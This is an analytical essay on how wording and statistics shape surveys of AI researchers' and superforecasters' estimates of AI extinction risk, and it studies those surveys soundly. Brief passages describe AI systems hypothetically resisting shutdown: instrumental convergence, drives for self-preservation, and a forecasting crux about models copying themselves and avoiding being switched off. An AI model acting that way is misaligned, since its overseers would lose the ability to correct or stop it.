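The long-run question produced a second oddity, which the medians don't show. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, while the three direct questions together averaged almost 17%, though nearly the same people answered both. The long-run figure should be at least as high, because "extremely bad" should cover extinction and probably most kinds of permanent disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. The format probably accounts for much of the gap, because dividing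 100% among five outcomes reminds respondents of the four alternatives, and any probability they give to "extremely bad" has to be taken from the others. Some respondents may also have thought that people could lose power to AI without the result being extremely bad.

Grace and colleagues suggest that similar answers to the long-run and direct questions indicate most respondents were thinking of extinction or disempowerment when they filled in the "extremely bad" box. The medians fit this interpretation, but the means are too far apart to support it much.

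Adding the 100-year limit lowered the mean answer slightly, from 16.2% to 14.4%, as it logically should. Taken literally, these means imply that respondents put almost nine-tenths of the risk in the next century. They may believe that, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit.

### Dates depend on wording even more

ESPAI's combined forecast, based on 1,714 people's answers, gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. The team asked 774 people about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast gave a 50% chance of that by 2116.

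Occupations consist more or less of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, but respondents put it 69 years later. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, so it isn't peculiar to one sample.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they list several differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them think of obstacles. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although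 the instructions told them to consider only whether automation was feasible.

The answer format also affected the forecasts. The team asked half of the respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence was within 10, 20 and 40 years. They asked the other half how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The first group put the 50% point 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away.

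The single date of 2047 combines the answers of two groups, one at about 2040 and the other at about 2057. The team weighted the two formats equally because nobody knows which is more accurate. Forecasting researchers call them the probability format and the quantile format. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) still describes "a significant gap" in the research on them.

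The 17-year difference between question formats is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast shortened between 2022 and 2023. That shift still looks real, since even the format with the longer forecast produced 34 years, less than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

The answers of 196 respondents, about 7% of the total, implied that a milestone was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. The team treated these answers as errors and removed them.

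### One chance in how many

The largest wording effect in this field comes from a survey of the American public. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, and his colleagues ran it alongside the 2022 forecasting tournament analysed in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). They asked 912 college graduates for the probability of various disasters by 2100. The median answer was 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

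The team then surveyed the same pool of people again with a different method. It first showed them ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Participants filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each disaster. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

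The estimate for AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government that took these numbers literally would treat a 2% risk as an emergency and could reasonably ignore a 1 in 30 million risk.

The experiment changed both the format of the answer and the examples shown beforehand. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". Someone who wants to say "possible but very unlikely" would then give a smaller probability when answering in odds, which fits the direction of the change. But this alone seems unlikely to produce a 600,000-fold drop, and the examples probably caused much of it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's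 *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed a test that would separate the two effects, in which one group sees rare events written as percentages and another sees fairly common events written as odds.

In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a podcast interview, Karger said that when his team removed the rarest events from the list of examples, several people chose the lowest probability left. Those people were apparently using the list to say "as unlikely as it gets", and their answers would have changed with the lowest probability on it. So the 1 in 30 million isn't obviously a better measure of what the public believes than the 2% was.

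### Whether researchers would move as far

ESPAI asked for percentages and showed no examples of rare events. If researchers reacted to odds as the graduates did, ESPAI's picture of the field would be badly wrong. Even if everyone's answer fell only tenfold, rather than 600,000-fold, a person who had said 50% would say 5%, and only those who had said 100% would still be at 10% or above.

Karger said in September 2024 that his team hadn't tried the method on experts or superforecasters, and nobody seems to have published such a test on AI researchers since. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be weaker among the tournament's experts because most of them had already formed views on the subject. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that something similar "might apply at some scale" to their respondents, though they think expertise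 and training with numbers might reduce it.

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that researchers who say 5% mean something tiny. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% and who felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, so it's hard to see why they would enter 5. She adds that if 5% really meant less than 1%, it would be unclear how to interpret the many answers of 10% or 50%.

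The spread of the answers supports her first point. For the question with the 100-year limit, the middle half of the answers spans 19.9 percentage points. Because the median is 5% and most answers are round numbers, that range almost certainly runs from 0.1% to 20%. About a quarter of the 655 respondents must therefore have answered 0.1% or less without anyone prompting them with lightning strikes. The people who answered 5% could also have given an answer that low.

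Her second point is weaker, because the college graduates' first answers also looked sensible. Their median for AI collapsed even though it had first been between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters and experts.

Grace also argues that if examples of rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, those who have thought most about AI risk would give low numbers, since they must have come across such examples, but in ESPAI they did not give low numbers. This is reasonable evidence about people with considered views, but weaker evidence about the respondents most like Karger's graduates, those who had hardly thought about AI risk.

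She also notes that, to her knowledge, researchers have seen this effect only once, and that the lower answers might not be more reliable. To settle that, Karger proposes testing different formats on events whose true rates are known, such as deaths from bee stings, to see which gives the most accurate answers. At the time of the interview, a project led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people and was finding that some formats were more accurate than others, though Karger wasn't sure the result would hold up.

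The experiment didn't involve researchers, so it isn't a strong reason to dismiss ESPAI's percentages as a record of their opinions. ESPAI already assigns different versions of its questions at random, so it could easily test the effect on researchers by having one group answer in odds.

### Extinction "or similar"

The direct questions combine human extinction and permanent disempowerment, so the answers don't show how much probability a researcher gives each. A researcher who gives a 10% chance to everyone dying and 0% to disempowerment would answer 10%. So would one who gives 1% to everyone dying and 9% to a future in which people live comfortably but machines permanently make all the important decisions.

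Grace explains in AI Impacts' FAQ that she made the questions broader than extinction to capture any scenario that would effectively be the end of humanity, including those with survivors. She counts the resulting ambiguity among the survey's main limitations. Some respondents wrote in that they had other outcomes in mind, which is some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the answers. Grace warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, especially as "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind.

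Journalists have shortened the question anyway. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* does so in its headline, and its first sentence applies the 5% to AI that will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". That wording is close to the loss-of-control question, for which the median was 10%. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called the 5% an "average" for extinction. The 5% was the median, but most readers take "average" to be the mean, which was between 9% and 19%.

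An article can also switch from one outcome to another partway through. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported that researchers calculate the risk of human extinction, and in the next sentence gave odds of 10%, 20% or more for "AI catastrophe". Readers would naturally take these as the odds of extinction, although many people use "catastrophe" for much smaller disasters. A consensus assessment, which carries more authority, makes the same mistake if it uses "extinction" for what the questionnaire called "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

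### Fives, tens and fifties

People asked for a probability tend to give round numbers. Few researchers have any basis for choosing between 6% and 7%, so they answer 5% or 10%, and the median is usually a round number too. It can therefore stay the same while opinion changes, then jump when a few people's answers move from the lower half to the upper half. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for the "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, but the median was 5% in both years, so a writer who saw only the medians would think nothing had changed.

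Rounding also makes the median look more precise than it is. If a large block of respondents around the middle all typed 5, a new sample would nearly always have a median of 5% again. That would show that 5 is a popular answer, not that researchers have measured the risk at 5%. Rounding affects the share of respondents above a threshold too, since "more than 10%" leaves out everyone who typed exactly 10.

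People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea, and psychologists call the resulting excess of 50% answers the fifty-fifty blip. Mandel and Irwin (2023) tested ways of presenting probabilities on 1,202 people and found that numbers, with or without words, were less prone to the blip than words alone. That favours ESPAI's numerical questions over verbal ones, but some answers of 50 may still not be real estimates. If 8% of the people who answered the general extinction question typed 50 to mean "don't know", they would account for four percentage points of its 16.2% mean and would be counted among the most worried researchers in the survey.

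Grace says she wouldn't be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent. She points out that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. It would matter to a writer trying to distinguish researchers who think the risk is one in a hundred from those who think it is one in a million.

### Deciding which figures to cite

Changing the wording doesn't always change the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, they gave some respondents an extra example about reducing bias in AI models, and the answers were statistically indistinguishable. The only way to know whether wording affects a particular figure is to compare versions. ESPAI is unusually useful for this because its team wrote several versions and published the results of each.

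A writer should quote the question wording behind any figure, or at least the words that name the outcome, and call the figure robust only if it holds across versions of the question. Only some of the claims people most often take from ESPAI 2023 meet this standard.

| Claim | Results across versions | Holds? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The median respondent gave an extinction-level outcome at least 5% | 5%, 5%, 10%, 5% | Yes |
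| The median respondent gave it 10% | Only when the question named loss of control | No |
| The average estimate was 9% | Means from 9.0% to 19.4% | No |
| Machines have an even chance of doing all human work by 2047 | About 2040 or 2057 for tasks, depending on format; 2116 for occupations | No |
| Respondents expected such machines sooner than in 2022 | 13 years sooner for tasks, 48 for occupations | Yes |

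Only looser claims hold across the different wordings. AI Impacts phrased one well in its summary of the results, writing that median respondents put "5% or more" on "human extinction or similar". In the abstract of the journal version, Grace and colleagues give the share of respondents who answered 10% or more as a range, introduced with "Depending on how we asked".

ESPAI tested only four wordings, all of which asked for a percentage. Each respondent answered two of the four questions, so the four medians are not independent confirmations. Until someone asks AI researchers for odds, a report should say that the 5% median was consistent across four wordings of a percentage question.

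## Turning individual answers into camps

In ESPAI 2023, 2,704 people gave a probability for "extremely bad" long-run outcomes such as human extinction. Respondents did not label themselves "concerned" or "unconcerned". A writer creates those groups by choosing a cutoff probability and counting everyone at or above it as concerned.

### Where the line falls

With a cutoff of 5%, the concerned camp is 57.8% of respondents. At 10% it is 38%, and at 25% it is about one in ten. As with the official's ten invented answers, the camp can be a majority or a small minority depending on the cutoff.

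Nothing in the data makes one of these cutoffs better than another. Grace and colleagues describe 5% or more as a "nontrivial possibility", which seems reasonable, but someone who would refuse to board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing might call 1% nontrivial too. When the team asked directly about extinction or similar disempowerment, the 25th percentile of answers seems to have been about 1%, so a camp starting at 1% would include roughly three-quarters of those respondents.

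The choice between "10% or more" and "more than 10%" also matters, because many people answer exactly 10%. The official's ten answers were 0, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15 and 50%. Four people gave "10% or more" but only two gave "more than 10%", so changing the phrase would halve her camp. The ESPAI preprint uses both phrases for the same result. In its text, up to 51.4% of respondents gave "greater than" a 10% chance of extinction or similar, while in a chart caption they gave "10% or higher". The caption must be right about the 51.4%, which comes from the question on loss of control. The median answer to that question was 10%, and it would have been higher if more than half of the people had answered above 10%.

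A cutoff that produces a majority in one survey may not do so in another. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, in which 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors gave a median probability of 2% to extremely bad outcomes. At least half of them therefore answered 2% or less, so those who answered 5% or more were a minority.

### Spread and precision

The general question about extinction or similar disempowerment received 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points (the interquartile range), almost certainly from 1% to 20%. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 points.

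The answers must be lopsided, with many bunched near zero and a long tail of high ones. If they formed a symmetrical bell curve, about two-thirds would lie within one standard deviation of the mean, between −7% and 39%, but nobody can give a negative probability.

A minority of high answers pulls the mean up. Everyone in the lower half answered 5% or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 of the mean's 16.2 points. The next quarter answered between 5% and 20% and contribute at most 5 points. The top quarter must contribute the remaining 8.7 points or more, which means their average answer was at least 34.8%. So a quarter of the respondents produced more than half of the mean. A writer who reports that "researchers put the risk at 16%" is giving a higher figure than most of them gave, since 53% answered below 10%.

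The standard error measures something else, namely how much the mean would vary if the team repeated the survey with new random samples of the same size. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers:

23 ÷ √1,321 ≈ 0.6 points

The 0.6 in "16.2%, plus or minus 0.6" is a standard error, which is small because many people answered and does not show that researchers nearly agree. In 2022, when only 149 people answered the same question, the standard error was 1.8 points. In 2023 it was a third of that, even though the standard deviation had risen slightly, from 22.1 to 23 points. Grace and colleagues make the same point about their chart of forecast dates, where the 2023 band is narrower because the sample was larger, not because views converged.

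The standard error can be small even when respondents disagree widely. Suppose half of the 1,321 people had answered 0% and the other half 32.4%. The mean would still be 16.2%, and the standard error would be even smaller, at about 0.4 points, though every answer would be more than 16 points from the mean.

### Ten answers, three averages

The median of the official's ten answers is 5% and the mean is 10%. Forecasting researchers often recommend a third way of combining probabilities, the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, she would turn each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25. Then she would multiply the ten odds, take the tenth root, and turn the result back into a probability.

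The geometric mean of odds has the advantage of responding to very low answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of ESPAI's answers about dates, gives an example with two forecasters. If one says 1% and the other 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the first forecaster's answer is tenfold lower, at 0.1%, the ordinary mean is still about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds drops to 1.0%.

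The official can't use it as it stands, because one of her ten people answered 0%. Odds of zero make the whole product zero, so the result is 0% whatever the other nine said. She might guess that this person meant some tiny probability, but the result then depends on her guess:

| What she takes the 0% to mean | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 10.1% | 5.2% |
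| 0.1% | 5% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| One in a million | 5% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Exactly 0% | 5% | 10.0% | 0% |

Adamczewski had the same problem with the ESPAI data on dates, where many people's fitted forecasts were practically 0 or 1 for almost any year. He tried replacing the extreme values with milder ones, but decided that the choice of cut-off was too subjective, and affected the results too much, for a headline figure. The extinction answers would have the same problem, since AI Impacts suspects that many of the 0% and 1% entries stand for tiny fractions of a percent.

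The geometric mean of odds is meant to combine several forecasts into the best single one, so it matters mainly to someone using the survey as evidence of the risk. For describing opinion, the median and the middle half of the answers are easier to defend. None of the three averages shows how many people are in each camp. For example, ten people who all answered 10% would have the same mean as the official's ten, whose answers range from 0% to 50%.

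### Optimists in the concerned camp

The same person can fit both of the camps that writers often call "optimists" and "pessimists". On ESPAI's long-run question, for example, someone could reasonably put 30% on extremely good, 30% on fairly good, 20% on neutral, 10% on fairly bad and 10% on extremely bad. This person thinks good outcomes are three times as likely as bad ones, but also belongs to the concerned camp if it includes everyone who puts at least 10% on extremely bad.

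About a third of the real respondents were both optimistic and concerned at the 5% line. The shares already given fill in the rest of the picture:

| | At least 5% on extremely bad | Under 5% | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thought good outcomes likelier than bad | 33% | 35% | 68% |
| Everyone else | 25% | 7% | 32% |
| Total | 58% | 42% | 100% |

Optimists were less likely than other respondents to give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance (48% compared with about 78%). Of the respondents who thought bad outcomes were more likely than good ones, 58.6% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

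Optimism can also change without concern changing. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability of extremely good outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, while the median for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%. On a single scale from optimist to pessimist, this would appear as a move toward pessimism, although the median estimate of catastrophe was the same.

### Whether separate groups exist

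A line will divide any set of answers in two, including answers that vary smoothly from low to high. If researchers really formed two groups, we would expect a pile of low answers, a thinly populated stretch, and then a second pile. The published threshold shares allow a rough check:

| Probability given to "extremely bad" | Share of respondents | Share per percentage point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5% | 42% | 8.4% |
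| 5% to under 10% | 20% | 4.0% |
| 10% to under 25% | 28% | 1.9% |
| 25% or more | 10% | 0.1% |

The figures in the last column fall at every step, so the answers look like one large group with a long tail. Bands this wide could hide a small cluster, for instance around 50%. Still, a cutoff at 10% doesn't seem to fall between two separate groups, and someone who answered 8% probably has more in common with someone who answered 10% than with someone who answered 0%.

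Other ESPAI questions give a different impression. Adamczewski plotted the probability each respondent gave to machines being able to do every occupation by a given year. For 2080 and 2100 he found one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, and called opinion "extremely polarised". When the question was about machines doing every *task*, which means nearly the same thing, he found no strong double peak for any year. Some of the clustering may come from his method, since he had to estimate most of these probabilities from curves fitted to three answers per person. But random samples of the same researchers answered both questions, so polarisation that appeared with only one wording can't be a fixed feature of the field.

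### Two clusters of beliefs

The best-known claim that AI experts fall into two groups comes from Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 answered. Most of those emailed were NeurIPS authors, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work.

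Respondents first rated how well they knew some terms from machine learning and AI safety. Then they rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four short passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The passages made little difference. Field had built the statements from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, using the AI model Claude to extract the experts' main objections to worrying about AI.

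Field found that people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Field calls this view "AI as controllable tool". The opposite view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", combines the belief that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control with the belief that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

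These are clusters of beliefs, and the paper doesn't count how many people belong to each. It links two beliefs when their correlation is at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that cut-off, answers to one statement account for only about 6% of the variation in answers to the other, so many people can hold beliefs from both clusters. Some 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them (the abstract gives 78%). These add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least one in five held a characteristic belief from each cluster.

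The questionnaire probably also made the answers more likely to split into for and against, because most of its statements are objections to AI safety or replies to those objections. Respondents were not asked for a probability on any of the nine statements, so nobody can match the clusters to ESPAI's threshold shares.

The paper's other widely quoted figure is that only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. For example, a system that books train tickets and one that proves theorems would both have a reason to avoid being switched off, because each would do better at its task if it kept running. But 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and the other 63% had either never heard of it or *only* heard of it. At least 37%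 had therefore heard of it, so the abstract's figure is too low.

The sample is too small for fine comparisons. The published breakdown by profession (66.3% academics, 16.3% in industry, 9.3% in AI safety) fits a total of 86 people, which would include only eight safety researchers. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15%, probably three or four people, thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, and that only 87 respondents reached the last third of the survey.

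The clusters in *Why do Experts Disagree* are patterns of belief, but a later economics paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), cites it as identifying "two polarized camps" among AI experts. That wording suggests that most experts belong to one camp or the other, which the survey didn't test.

However, Field's later *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) draws on the 25 interviews about automated AI research and describes two independent disagreements, one about whether AI could improve itself past human ability and the other about whether that would be good or bad. This gives four combinations, so someone who thinks runaway self-improvement is likely may look forward to it. The largest group in the survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard, which sorted people rather than beliefs, was similarly mixed.

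### Histogram, threshold shares or named camps

A report can display these answers in three main ways. A histogram, a bar chart of how many people gave each answer, requires the fewest assumptions. Readers can see the bunching near zero, the long tail and any gaps, and decide for themselves where to divide the camps. The spikes at 5, 10 and 50 come from rounding and need a note saying so. But a histogram of one answer can't show the overlap between optimism and concern. Grace and colleagues show it with a chart that gives each of 800 randomly chosen respondents a thin vertical bar, divided according to the probabilities they gave to the five outcomes.

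Officials and journalists can't quote a chart. They will look for a number, and if the text doesn't supply one they may take the mean. Threshold shares can go straight into a sentence, and readers understand them without knowing statistics. A single share hides the writer's choice of threshold, so a report should give at least three and fix the thresholds before looking at the results. It should also put the shares in the same sentence, because if 58%, 38% and 10% appear in separate paragraphs, people will probably quote only one of them. ESPAI's reports give equal prominence to the forecasts for tasks and for occupations, but Adamczewski found evidence that other people have repeated the task forecast far more often.

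For the date forecasts, Adamczewski recommends wording that gives the range of the middle half of respondents along with the median. The same approach works for extinction, where the median was 5% and the middle half of answers ran from about 1% to 20%. This gives readers a sense of the disagreement without a cutoff that sorts respondents into camps.

Named camps are easy to remember but hard to justify. A label such as "doomers" or "sceptics" implies that the members share a worldview, when the writer knows only that their answers fell on the same side of a cutoff. It also hides the third of ESPAI respondents who were both optimistic and concerned. Names make sense when researchers recruit people for their opposed views, as one forecasting project did, because the groups already exist before the count. For a survey of a whole field, "respondents who gave at least 10%" is clumsier than "the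 concerned camp", but readers can see exactly who is included.

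## Setting researchers beside trained forecasters

Threshold shares describe what AI researchers believe, but not whether people with good forecasting records would agree. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gave AI specialists and superforecasters the same questions and paid them to persuade each other. Afterward, the median AI expert's probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was still about eight times the median superforecaster's.

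### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The 89 superforecasters had records of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. To find experts, the institute wrote to university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Analysts chose 80 from hundreds of applicants after reviewing their publications and work histories. Of these, 32 were AI experts, and the rest specialised in biological, nuclear or climate risks or in long-run risks generally.

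Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams. Finally, the members of each team read another team's written case and could revise their forecasts again.

The institute could pay for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, but nobody in 2022 could check a forecast for 2100. For questions beyond 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants give their own forecast and also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say. Suppose a participant puts extinction at 10%, but predicts that the median superforecaster will say 0.5% and the median expert 3%. If she is right about the two medians, she scores well, whatever the true risk or her own forecast. The method gives people a reason to learn how others think. The institute also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

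The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Both definitions are narrower than ESPAI's "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". ESPAI's wording could cover a future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of machines, but neither of the tournament's definitions would.

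### What each group forecast

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Group | Answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
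| Extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The gap shrinks for later dates. The experts' median probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, about 37 times by 2050 and about 8 times by 2100. So part of the disagreement seems to be about when extinction could happen, not only whether it will.

The superforecasters gave low figures, but they didn't dismiss AI risk. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was about five times their median for extinction from nuclear weapons. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. A government that cites 0.38% as a reason to ignore AI risk would be drawing a conclusion that the forecasters didn't draw.

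Karger and colleagues say that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The format may be part of the reason. One participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled that teammates were mostly anonymous usernames and that their feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the participant had forgotten the details.

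### Eight more weeks of argument

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and more contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project, which had 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had each put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put that chance above 10%. It found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

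The participants read background material, argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls, mostly with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of the population or the economy lasting at least a million years.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The arguments did not cause all of this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI that spring, just after GPT-4 came out.

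The institute picked these people because they disagreed, so neither median describes the opinion of any wider population, and a report shouldn't quote the 20% as what "AI experts" think. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, seems to present the same project, so a report that cites both publications should count them as one study.

The two groups agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains (the medians were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). They also gave fairly similar chances of something going badly wrong over the next thousand years, if that includes a halving of the population or a steep fall in human well-being as well as extinction:

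| When one of these bad outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. The concerned group expected nearly all the danger to come this century, while the sceptics spread it over ten centuries. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100 at 32%, and the sceptics put it at 1%.

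### Which near-term events would change minds

Much of the project was a search for "cruxes", events whose outcome would change people's beliefs about the long-run risk. Participants suggested events observable by 2030 and, for each one, gave their probability of catastrophe if it happened.

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues work through one typical pair, a sceptic who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.2% and a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%. If the answer is yes, the gap grows from about 23 percentage points to about 30, because the concerned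 person becomes much more worried. If it is no, the gap shrinks to about 19. Weighted by how likely the pair thought each answer was, the expected gap falls by only about one point.

Near-term events could persuade the sceptics, but the sceptics can't consistently expect them to. A consistent forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ever moving up to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

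Each group would learn most from a change of view on its own side. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, and the median sceptic's wouldn't change.

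### Testing the explanations for the gap

The most common objection to the experts' numbers is that the tournament attracted people who were already worried. In a survey of participants, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have cared more about the subject than those who left.

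This probably widened the gap but is unlikely to account for most of it. ESPAI recruited from lists of published authors without mentioning risk, and its respondents gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years. The tournament's AI experts gave 3% for extinction by 2100. The figures aren't directly comparable, because ESPAI's outcome is broader and its respondents spent minutes on the question instead of months. Still, if enthusiasm had produced the 3%, ordinary AI researchers' estimates would probably have been much closer to the superforecasters'. The superforecasters are a selected group too, since they earned their title on questions where the world mostly didn't change much.

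Another possibility is that the superforecasters hadn't understood the case for worrying. Several readers of the 2022 results suspected this, and the follow-up partly tested it. The sceptics read the arguments, and most attended question sessions with risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group would. The sceptics barely changed their estimates, which counts against the idea that they just needed a better explanation. But they were a hard group to persuade, because the institute had chosen eleven people whose estimates were still below 1% after hearing the case in a four-month tournament. This excluded any superforecaster whom the arguments had persuaded in 2022.

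A better-supported explanation is that the groups reason from different starting points. Superforecasters like to begin with a base rate, how often similar things have happened before. Nothing has wiped out humanity so far, and large changes usually take longer than people predict, so the sceptics began with a probability close to zero. The concerned group began with what happened to other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that humans will go on living safely beside something much more intelligent.

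The starting point matters a lot because both groups reasoned in chains of steps. If five things must all go wrong for humanity to die out, and each has a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If instead five things must all go right for humanity to survive, with the same 50% chance for each, the probability of survival is about 3% and the probability of extinction is about 97%. One concerned participant called these two styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". No survey result shows which is correct for AI, and people who differ on this could agree about every fact in the news and still give very different probabilities of extinction.

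Poor incentives may also have played a part. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. Nobody would survive to be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views as the risk of embarrassment faded. The people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

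Reciprocal scoring was meant to help with the weak incentives for long-range forecasts, and in both groups the people who scored best gave lower risks. Among the top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%. Superforecasters' advantage on this scoring came from predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together. Weak incentives are a reason to trust both groups' long-range numbers less, but they don't show which group is closer to the truth.

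### How accurate the groups have been so far

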